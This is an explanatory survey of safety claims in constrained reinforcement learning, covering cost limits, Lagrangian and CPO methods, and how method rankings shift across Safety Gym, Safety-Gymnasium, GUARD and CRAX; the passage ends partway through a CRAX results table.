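# Comparing safety claims in reinforcement learning and simulated driving

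## What a safety claim in reinforcement learning is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which in research is usually a simulator, such as one of a small robot on an open floor or a car in motorway traffic. At every step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward, which is higher when things go well. OpenAI's *Part 1* sets out the standard vocabulary for beginners. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, now almost always a neural network whose weights change during training. An episode is one run through the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all the ways an episode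 might unfold.

That goal does not include safety. If the agent is rewarded for reaching a target quickly and the shortest route crosses a danger zone, it will learn to cross the zone. Safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent this, and papers in the field often claim that a new method A is safer than an older method B. Read literally, the claim is about the two algorithms in general, but the experiments measure only how they performed in a particular simulator, under one definition of danger and one tolerance for it, after a certain amount of training and tuning. If any one of these conditions changes, B may be the safer method.

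### Return, cost and the cost limit

Researchers measure safety separately from performance by adding a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events. In its simplest form the cost is 1 on any step where the agent does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard, and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the Safety Gym tasks, argues for keeping this signal out of the reward. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. The paper's objection is that nobody can tell before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also does not keep the agent within bounds while it is still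 learning.

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts the two signals into one problem. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent's task: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and a cost limit, d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost, the problem is:

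maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, with several costs and a limit for each, but most of the relevant comparisons use only one cost.

Under this formula, a policy is either safe or unsafe. With d at 25, policies with costs of 24 and 2 both count as safe, and the one that earns more reward ranks higher. Ray and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That argument is more convincing for wear on a robot's joints than for collisions.

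The limit also applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it satisfies any limit of 24 or more. Stricter versions cap the probability of a bad episode or the average cost of the worst episodes, but experiments still most often use the plain average.

A limit can also be too loose to test anything. If an agent trained for reward alone already stays under d, meeting the limit requires no loss of reward, and every competent method passes. A useful limit is binding, meaning that the reward-only agent would break it. Careful comparisons therefore include a reward-only agent.

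Theory usually discounts later steps, so an event late in an episode counts for less, while results tables usually give the undiscounted total. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fast new suite of simulated safety tasks, defines the problem with discounted cost but reports undiscounted cost. If an agent is unsafe on one step in forty throughout a 1,000-step episode, its undiscounted cost is 25, but its discounted cost is about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

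### How training methods respond to the limit

The most familiar way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts cost from reward with a weight, the multiplier, and adjusts that weight as training goes on. Writing λ for the multiplier, the agent maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). After each round of training the algorithm measures the agent's cost and applies this rule, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives in symbols:

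new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − d))

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) starts the multiplier at 1 and uses a step size of 0.035. With a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 45, the rule raises the multiplier to 1.7, so each unit of cost penalises the agent more. If the cost falls to 15 in the next round, the multiplier drops to 1.35. The multiplier cannot go below zero, because a negative value would reward the agent for being unsafe.

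So the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but still has to choose the starting multiplier and the step size. OmniSafe warns that results are sensitive to both, because high values may leave the agent with little reward and low values may let it break the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the ordinary rule reacts only to the accumulated excess of cost over the limit, so the cost overshoots and then swings back and forth. Their PID variant, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in engineering, adds two terms. One responds to the current excess and damps the swings. The other responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the agent breaks the limit.

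Either rule needs an ordinary learning algorithm underneath, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed to improve return through small updates. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent. PPO with the ordinary multiplier rule is called PPO-Lagrangian and is a standard baseline, an existing method that researchers compare with their own. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network on random samples of stored experience to predict the return that follows each available action, and then favours the action with the highest prediction. Neither PPO nor DQN includes a cost limit.

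Four other methods build the limit into the update. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), from Achiam and colleagues, considers only policies close to the current one and chooses the step that most improves return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) proposes FOCOPS as a simpler successor. FOCOPS first computes the best update that satisfies the constraint, whether or not the neural network can represent it, and then moves the network as close to that update as it can. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents P3O, which adds to PPO's objective a penalty that is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit and grows once it is not. *CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier and takes a step to raise reward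 when the estimated cost is acceptable and a step to lower cost when it is not.

The papers that introduced FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO each reported that their method outperformed the earlier constrained methods they tested. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues tested these three and four other safe methods in the same suite and found that none dominated across tasks, though the original results could still be correct.

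### Driving papers mostly report something else

Constrained reinforcement learning reports two numbers against a limit. Much of the work on learned driving instead uses a single reward that adds points for speed or progress and subtracts points for a crash. It trains an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO on that reward and reports a collision rate or a success rate, without setting a limit.

A crash penalty in such a reward is in effect a Lagrange multiplier fixed at one value, and the level of risk it permits stays implicit. For example, if a car loses 10 points for a crash and gains half a point for a successful overtake, overtaking raises the expected reward whenever the risk of a crash is below 5 per cent, ignoring whatever the car would have earned later in the episode. The designer did not choose that threshold directly. It follows from two numbers that may have been picked to make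 training run smoothly. Spoor and colleagues point out that a fixed multiplier can in principle give the same solution as the constrained problem if it has the right value, but that value is hard to find.

The combined return is also a poor measure of safety, because a car can raise it by driving faster and crashing slightly more often. Collision rates are better. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost per episode is exactly the collision rate, and a limit of 0.02 means at most two crashes per hundred episodes on average. Success rates need more care, because papers differ on what else counts as failure. Suppose that in a hundred episodes one car succeeds 90 times, crashes 4 times and runs out of time 6 times, while another succeeds 93 times, crashes 6 times and runs out of time once. The second car has the higher success rate but crashes 50% more often.

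The traditions overlap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) treats risk in driving as a separate function alongside the objective and limits the size of each policy update, much as CPO does. In the other direction, one of Tomilin and colleagues' baselines is a version of PPO that counts cost as negative reward.

### What has to be fixed before "A is safer than B" means anything

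A safety claim depends first on the simulator, which determines which dangers exist. The simulator sets the physics, the layout of obstacles and, in driving, how the other vehicles behave. If those vehicles brake for a reckless car, every policy looks safer than it would if they didn't. The reward determines how strong the incentive to take risks is. A car rewarded mainly for speed gains more by driving through a narrow gap than one rewarded for arriving.

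A safety claim also depends on how cost is defined, because the definition determines what the limit means. Safety Gym by default assigns a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe interaction, while CRAX includes hazard regions where the cost grows the further in the agent goes. A limit of 25 therefore means something different in each case. Zhang and colleagues tested P3O with a limit of 50 on one task and 0.5 on another, but we can't tell which test was stricter without knowing what a unit of cost represents in each.

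A comparison can go wrong at the baseline without anyone noticing, because a method's name does not specify its settings. In their main experiments, Stooke and colleagues gave the proportional term of their PID rule a strength of 0.25 or 1. Spoor and colleagues ran a PID baseline with a strength of 0.0001 and the derivative term switched off, a choice they list as a limitation. A reader who sees only "PID" in a results table could assume the two baselines were the same.

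The remaining parts describe the amount of evidence. They are the training budget, the number of seeds, and the number of episodes in the final average. A seed fixes the randomness of one training run, so using several seeds shows how much results vary. Two recent careful studies that both include PPO-Lagrangian and a PID variant show how much the parts can differ.

| Part of the claim | Tomilin and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues |
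|---|---|---|
| Simulator | CRAX, eight tasks at three difficulty levels | Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, eight tasks |
| Cost limit | 25 | 10 and 25 for navigation, 25 and 400 for tasks with a speed limit |
| Methods | Seven safe methods, plus PPO | Fixed multiplier, ordinary update, PID update |
| Training budget | 500 million steps | 35 million steps |
| Seeds | 10 | 10 |
| Final average | 128 test episodes with the finished policy | Last 5 per cent of training |

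The budgets differ by a factor of about 14, so a method that learns slowly but eventually performs well could look poor in the study with the smaller budget and good in the other. The last row also affects the comparison, because an average over the end of training describes a policy that is still changing, while test episodes describe the policy that someone would use.

### An invented example: moving the limit from 10 to 25

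The figures below are invented. Two methods have each produced one finished policy, and nothing about either policy changes. Only d moves.

| | Return | Cost | Verdict at d = 10 | Verdict at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 14 | 8 | Feasible, wins | Feasible, loses |
| Method B | 20 | 19 | Not feasible, loses | Feasible, wins |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, and Tomilin and colleagues award a win to the safe method with the highest reward. Under these rules, A wins at a limit of 10 because B exceeds it. At a limit of 25, both keep within it and B wins on return. A still has less than half of B's cost, so an author could truthfully write that A is safer and that B is the better safe method. At a limit of 5, neither would qualify as safe.

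The scoring rule can change the result again. When two agents both keep the limit and have trained for equally long, Ray and colleagues also compare their cost per step over all of training. One agent wins only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. If A had had the lower cost per step, neither agent would win at d = 25.

Now suppose that B's cost of 19 is an average over five seeds, with costs of 12, 15, 19, 22 and 27. B is feasible on average at a limit of 25, but the policy with a cost of 27 is not. Spoor and colleagues warn of this problem in their own results, which varied widely even across ten seeds.

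Keeping the policies fixed is a simplification that makes the arithmetic easier. A Lagrangian method trains towards the limit it is given, so at d = 25 both methods would normally produce new policies with new figures. Spoor and colleagues retrained for each limit, and the best method still depended on the limit.

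## Safety Gym and the first common test

Before 2019, papers on safe reinforcement learning rarely used the same test. When Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017, they used their own tasks and compared methods by how often and how far the cost curves spiked above the limit. Other groups counted how many times an agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that these differences in environments and evaluation procedures made it hard to compare methods or identify promising research directions. An earlier collection, AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), covered several safety problems in small grid worlds, but only one of its environments measured safe exploration.

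Safe exploration means avoiding harm while the agent is still learning. In a simulator, it hardly matters if an agent crashes ten thousand times before it learns to steer. Ray and his co-authors expected that simulators would prove too crude for problems involving people, and that researchers would therefore increasingly train agents in the real world, where crashes do harm. Safety Gym, their proposed common test, therefore measures safety during training as well as the safety of the finished policy. It consists of a toolkit for building environments and a fixed set of ready-made ones. They published it with results for five algorithms.

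### Robots, tasks and hazards

Every environment puts one robot on a cluttered floor in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simplest robot, Point, slides in two dimensions with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk.

Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a target, and a new target appears each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons lights up. In Push, it moves a box to a target. The robot gets small rewards for progress as well as a bonus for success, because a robot rewarded only for success might rarely achieve it by chance.

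The robot can violate safety requirements in five ways. It can enter a hazard (a circle on the floor with no physical presence), knock a fragile vase, hit a fixed pillar, press the wrong button, or touch a gremlin, which is a moving object. These call for different skills, because a robot can drive straight through a hazard, while a gremlin can run into a robot that is standing still.

Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and is for debugging. Level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so there are 18 constrained environments. The cost function does not always match common sense. At level 1, Goal contains a vase and Push contains a pillar, and the robot can hit either without incurring a cost.

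Safety Gym randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. However, Safety Gym does not reserve any layouts for testing. The agent faces new layouts in its final episodes, but they come from the same distribution as the ones it trained on.

The Safety Gym environments output costs but don't set a cost limit, d. Ray and colleagues left that choice to the system's designer, so a policy can't be called safe or unsafe on Safety Gym until someone picks a limit. The familiar limit of 25 comes from their own experiments, in which they used it for all 18 environments, whether sparse or crowded.

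### The protocol

The experiments use the default yes-or-no cost and fold all the dangers into it, so a robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard still gets a cost of 1 for that step. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. If r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the agent's problem is:

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ 25

The limit thus allows the robot to be unsafe on 2.5 per cent of steps. The protocol takes three measurements from each training run: the average return per episode, J_r; the average cost per episode, J_c; and the cost rate,

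ρ_c = sum of all costs during training ÷ number of training steps

The return and cost at the end of training describe the finished policy, while the cost rate, ρ_c, covers all of training. With 1,000-step episodes, the average training episode stays within the cost limit if ρ_c is at most 0.025. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, so a run at that rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues called the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and defended it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a running total, it allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths, although a very long run can dilute a terrible start. It also counts every unsafe step, whereas some other measures count only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues conceded that it misses instability. For example, if the limit is 25 per episode, a run whose episodes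 alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, even though half the episodes in the first run have twice the permitted cost.

Returns and costs differ a lot between environments, so the protocol divides each result by what ordinary PPO, trained for reward alone, reached in the same environment:

normalised return = J_r ÷ J_r of PPO

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) ÷ max(ε, J_c of PPO − d), with ε = 0.000001

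normalised cost rate = ρ_c ÷ ρ_c of PPO

If PPO ends with a cost of 85 and a constrained method with 31, PPO exceeds the limit of 25 by 60 and the constrained method exceeds it by 6, so the constrained method's normalised violation is 0.1. Any cost of 25 or less scores zero, so a very cautious result in one environment cannot cancel out a breach in another. The tiny ε prevents division by zero, but the score makes sense only where PPO exceeds the limit. If PPO stayed within it, a method that exceeded it by one unit would score a million.

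Every feasible agent outranks every infeasible one, but this rule is slightly less strict when results are averaged over many environments. The average violation should be zero or within noise of zero. Among algorithms that meet this condition, one beats another if it has both a higher return and a lower cost rate.

### The results

Two of the five algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignore cost. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is PPO's predecessor and puts an explicit cap on how far the policy may move in one update. The other three are CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

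| | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but ranks below both because its violation was 59 per cent of PPO's. The rule does not rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

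That tie depends on which environments are averaged. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six for researchers with less computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return, 0.565 to 0.38, and the lower cost rate, 0.322 to 0.323. It therefore wins under the rule as written, although a cost-rate difference of 0.001 from three seeds is too small to be meaningful.

The Lagrangian methods' low violations are less impressive when the Doggo results are viewed separately. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. Both stayed close to the cost limit but achieved almost nothing. Ordinary PPO could make Doggo walk, and the constrained methods could steer Point past hazards, but no method learned to make Doggo walk safely. A feasibility-first ranking does not penalise this, since it places a robot that does nothing useful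 at a cost of 10 above a very capable one at a cost of 26.

It is also unclear how much of the lost return was due to the safety limit itself. Nobody knew the highest return a policy could reach within the limit in these environments, so a score of 0.24 could reflect a demanding limit or a weak algorithm. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" leaned towards the second explanation and called for stronger or better-tuned algorithms. Its experiments used three seeds for each environment, with settings tuned by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably. The paper warned readers not to take the results as the best each class could do.

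### Why CPO went from winner to loser

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found the reverse. They compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method that they ran with the same trust-region updates. In their Circle task, the agent earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe strip. In Gather, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit, but it overshot and overcorrected first.

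CPO's main claimed advantage was thus safety during training, but on Safety Gym it did worse than TRPO-Lagrangian in this respect too, with a cost rate of 0.646 against 0.265. Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of Safety Gym, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the poor result.

The comparison between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative because both make trust-region updates. They differ mainly in the multiplier, which TRPO-Lagrangian carries over from one update to the next, while CPO computes a new one each time. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) cites the Safety Gym results as evidence that simpler methods can match or beat trust-region ones. The table supports a narrower claim, since TRPO-Lagrangian is also a trust-region method and had the higher return of the two Lagrangian methods.

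#### Approximation error

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO. At each update, CPO treats the cost as a linear function of the network's weights, which is accurate only near the current policy. If no permitted step appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a step meant only to lower the cost.

The theory behind CPO allows for some error. It guarantees only that the cost after an ideal update satisfies

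J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here δ caps the change in the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε_C is the largest shift in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of actions causes in any state. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. With those values the last term is about 5,600 times ε_C, so even an ε_C of 0.01 would permit a cost 56 above the limit. The guarantee is too loose to rule out the breaches on Safety Gym, so they do not contradict it.

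Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but their multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit, so the penalty eventually grows large enough to offset an error that recurs at every update. CPO doesn't accumulate past violations in this way and can miss the limit by a similar amount each time. This is probably the main reason the Lagrangian methods did better at meeting the limit.

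Later work mostly agrees about CPO's weakness. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CPO failed on Safety Gym with the Car robot because its cost-lowering step did not lower the cost. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) argues more generally that CPO's approximation matches the real problem less closely as the system gets larger and more complex.

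#### Harder tasks

The Safety Gym paper also infers that its environments were harder than those CPO had faced before. That may be right, but the paper infers it from CPO's failure, so it cannot also explain that failure. The results for each robot give some independent support. CPO's normalised violation was 0.353 with Point, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo, so Doggo accounts for three-fifths of CPO's total. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did.

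A difficult body can't fully explain CPO's failures, though. CPO had handled a humanoid with ten controls in 2017, but on Safety Gym it exceeded the limit even with Point, which has two. The random, crowded layouts may matter more. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO broke the limit in four of five tasks. Two of the five were versions of Circle, the type of task where CPO first succeeded, so it must have broken the limit on at least one of them.

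The amount of data per update also differed. For Point and Car, Safety Gym used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. In the 2017 version of Circle with a point robot, a batch of 50,000 steps held at least 769 episodes, because each lasted no more than 65 steps. An average over 30 episodes is about five times as noisy as one over 769, other things being equal, and CPO uses that average to estimate how far it is from the limit. But CPO still did well with the 2017 humanoid, where batches held as few as 50 episodes, so noise is at most a contributing cause.

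#### The missing failure predictor

The original CPO experiments had a safety margin that Safety Gym left out. In all but one of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added that probability to the cost, so CPO constrained a deliberately inflated cost. The predictor also turned an abrupt yes-or-no signal into a smooth one, which suits a linear approximation. Without the predictor, Safety Gym's cost is a sparse yes-or-no failure signal, which *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) identifies as a difficulty for CPO.

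In the 2017 paper, CPO still nearly satisfied the limit when tested without the predictor. In Gather with the point robot, an experiment that never used the predictor, CPO tracked the limit almost exactly. Leaving out the predictor therefore probably made CPO's results on Safety Gym worse, but it seems unlikely to have caused a violation of 0.593 by itself. Rerunning Safety Gym with the predictor restored would show how much it matters.

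#### Tuning

Tuning could have biased both comparisons. The 2017 paper tested only two learning rates for the Lagrangian multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for the better one. A wider search might have produced a stronger baseline for CPO. In 2019 the researchers tuned every class of algorithm by hand, so it is unclear whether CPO was tuned as well as the others.

Bad tuning in one paper is unlikely to explain why CPO exceeded its cost limit, because two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) ran CPO with a cost limit of 25 on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and its average cost was above the limit on six. However, they trained it for only 1 to 3 million steps and acknowledge that it may need more. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost also stayed close to the limit or above it during training.

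The other half of the 2019 finding, that Lagrangian methods reliably stay within the limit, has held up less well. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also spent long periods above the limit in *SteinGate*. Liu and colleagues tested Lagrangian versions of two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, which reuse stored experience. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks and TD3-Lagrangian on three, sometimes only slightly.

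### Which parts of the protocol survived

The limit of 25 has outlasted much of the original test. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied it across three suites with different robots and dangers. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks for every method except one designed to aim for zero cost. Liu and colleagues kept it as the default and added stricter limits of 15 and 5.

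The same cost limit can be stricter in one paper than in another. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) keeps the limit of 25 but uses episodes of 500 steps, which doubles the permitted share of unsafe steps to 5 per cent if each one costs 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that cost scales in Safety-Gymnasium also vary by task. Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset, has its own convention. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and divides each cost by the limit, so that any score up to 1 counts as safe.

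Papers now rarely normalise results by PPO's. The offline paper scales returns between the worst and best episodes in its dataset, and Liu and colleagues report raw returns and costs. Liu and colleagues also include no reward-only agent, so readers cannot tell from their tables how much the cost limit reduces return. Hazra and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues both kept PPO as a reference.

Cost rate did not catch on either, although researchers still measure safety during training in other ways. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds up the cost over training for each task, which is close to the original idea. Belouadah and colleagues measure how quickly an agent gets back within the limit, how much reward it keeps while recovering, and how often it breaks the limit. Many papers just plot cost against training steps and tabulate the final policy's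 results. This is defensible while training stays in simulators, where unsafe steps hurt nobody.

Training cost is a poor substitute for testing the finished policy. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a method with an added vision-language signal ended two million steps of training with an average cost of 25.6, compared with 43.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. When the researchers tested the finished policies, the catastrophe rates were 11.3 and 12.5 per cent respectively, a difference too small to detect in 200 episodes. The agents acted partly at random during training but not during the test.

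Not all researchers have adopted the feasibility-first ranking. Tomilin and colleagues kept it. Hazra and colleagues say their method is consistently better than its rivals at keeping to the limit on Safety-Gymnasium, but in the same passage they say its policy often breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues print the two highest average returns for each task in bold, whatever the cost. On their simulated cheetah task, one of the bold returns is SAC-Lagrangian's 3,321.7, which came with a cost of 195.3, nearly eight times the limit. Their own SAC-based method had a return of 2,658.0 at zero cost, so it would have ranked well above SAC-Lagrangian under the 2019 rule.

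## Whether rankings survive a change of test suite

Safety Gym was the field's common test for only a few years. It connected to its physics engine, MuJoCo, through a package that received no updates after 2021. From 2022 onwards, research groups released a series of replacements. Each is a suite, a packaged set of tasks with its own physics, rewards, costs and default settings. Researchers often introduce a safer method after testing it on only one or two suites, so it matters whether a method that performs best on one suite also performs best on others.

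### What each successor changed

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reviews the scope of three projects that appeared in 2022. Bullet-Safety-Gym has navigation tasks in the Bullet physics engine and four safe methods. SafeRL-Kit, designed for autonomous driving, has five safe methods but leaves out CPO. safe-control-gym has simpler machines, such as a cart that balances a pole and a small quadrotor. It also lets researchers disturb a machine's inputs, states or inertia, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues note in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

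GUARD builds on Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit. It adds robot arms, a drone and several legged robots, as well as tasks such as chasing moving targets. It also adds hazards called "ghosts" that slowly follow the robot. All its methods build on TRPO and use the same network size, so differences in results should come from how each method handles safety. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero because they wanted policies with no violations.

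Safety-Gymnasium is the most direct successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues connected it to MuJoCo directly and added a racing car and a four-legged ant. They also adjusted the old Point and Car robots, which had wobbled too much while moving, so "Point Goal" is not quite the same task in the two suites. The most influential addition is a set of velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid receives a reward for running forward and a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The suite also includes camera-only tasks, multi-agent tasks and tasks for a pair of robotic hands. A companion library, SafePO, provides 16 algorithms.

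OmniSafe is a library, although papers sometimes call it a benchmark. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists dozens of algorithms, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO. A result "in OmniSafe" therefore usually comes from running OmniSafe's code on Safety-Gymnasium's tasks.

The costs in Safety-MuJoCo (2024) cover the robot's overall health as well as its speed, according to Gu, Shi and colleagues in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024). SafeOR-Gym (2025) tests safe methods on operations research (the mathematical planning of industrial and business operations) rather than robots.

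CRAX (2026) addresses slow simulation by running MuJoCo's physics on a graphics processor, with thousands of copies of a task in parallel. It reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Of the eight tasks, three involve navigation with the Point robot (Goal, Push and Circle), one uses a two-part arm (Reach), and four involve locomotion. In the locomotion tasks, a humanoid must keep to a speed limit (Velocity) or crouch under a low ceiling (Height), a two-legged walker must avoid stepping on marked patches (Pathway), and a six-legged spider must walk without letting certain feet touch the ground (Lift).

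The table gives the settings behind the published results for the main robot suites.

| Suite | Physics engine | Cost | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | MuJoCo | Binary: 1 on any unsafe step | 1,000 | 25 | 10 million for Point and Car |
| Safety-Gymnasium | MuJoCo, with Isaac Gym for the hands | Binary for speeding; a charge for entering or touching a danger | 1,000 on Ant Velocity | 25 | 1 to 35 million, depending on the paper |
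| GUARD | MuJoCo | A charge for entering or touching a danger | Up to 1,000 | 0 | 6 million, or 30 million for Ant and Walker |
| Safety-MuJoCo | MuJoCo | Combines speed and robot health | 1,000 | 30 to 1,400 | 8 million |
| CRAX | MJX, MuJoCo's accelerated version | Binary, graded or summed, depending on the task | 200 to 2,000 | 25 | 500 million |

CRAX's costs are the most varied. On the easiest level of Goal, the cost of one step is

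c = Σ k · max(0, 1 − distance to the hazard's centre ÷ hazard's radius)

where k is a fixed weight and the sum runs over all hazards. This cost is graded, because it rises from zero at a hazard's edge to k at its centre, and summed, because two overlapping hazards both count. A robot that clips the edges of hazards all day could easily pass in CRAX and fail under Safety Gym's binary cost.

Episode length varies within CRAX too, from 200 steps for Reach to 2,000 for Push. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the same limit would allow 12.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe in Reach and 1.25 per cent in Push.

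### CPO keeps its character

Four methods appear often enough to compare across suites: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O. No results table from Safety Gym, GUARD, Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX covers all four, so we have to compare them in pairs.

On Safety Gym, CPO got much higher return than the Lagrangian methods and broke the cost limit much more. The same pattern appears in GUARD, where Zhao and colleagues ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 45 combinations of robot, task and danger. CPO had the higher return in 43 of them and the higher cost in 39. With the ant on the Goal task, for example, CPO had a return of 60.2 and a cost of 8.1, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 35.0 and a cost of 2.8. CPO had both higher return and higher cost in 38 of the 45 tests, and five of the seven exceptions involve the drone. Each result averages only two seeds, too few to trust any single result, but chance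 is unlikely to explain 38 out of 45.

GUARD shows the same pattern but leads to a different verdict. Neither method met GUARD's limit of zero in any of the 45 tests, so neither is safe under a feasibility-first rule. Both stayed below the conventional limit of 25 in every test, and if the same policies were scored against that limit, CPO would win 43 tests to 2. This result is hypothetical, because both methods were trained towards zero and would have taken more risks under a higher limit.

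On Safety-Gymnasium, the claim that Lagrangian methods keep to the limit better than CPO holds for PPO-Lagrangian but is doubtful for TRPO-Lagrangian. In Ji and colleagues' results for 20 navigation and six velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit on 19 of the 26 and CPO on 14, the order that Safety Gym would suggest. TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest violation of all in the 2019 Safety Gym results, kept to the limit on only 12. It therefore ranks below CPO by number of tasks, although its breaches were smaller on average.

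CPO's record also depends on the type of task. It stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks but on only eight of the 20 navigation tasks. An evaluation using only the velocity tasks would reveal few problems.

### CRAX has no overall winner

Tomilin and colleagues found that no method dominated across 24 tests, one for each task at each difficulty level. The table gives each method's wins under their feasibility-first rule and the share of tests in which its cost stayed below 25.

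| Method | Wins out of 24 | Tests within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with the PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté, which shows the agent its remaining safety budget | 1 | 25% |

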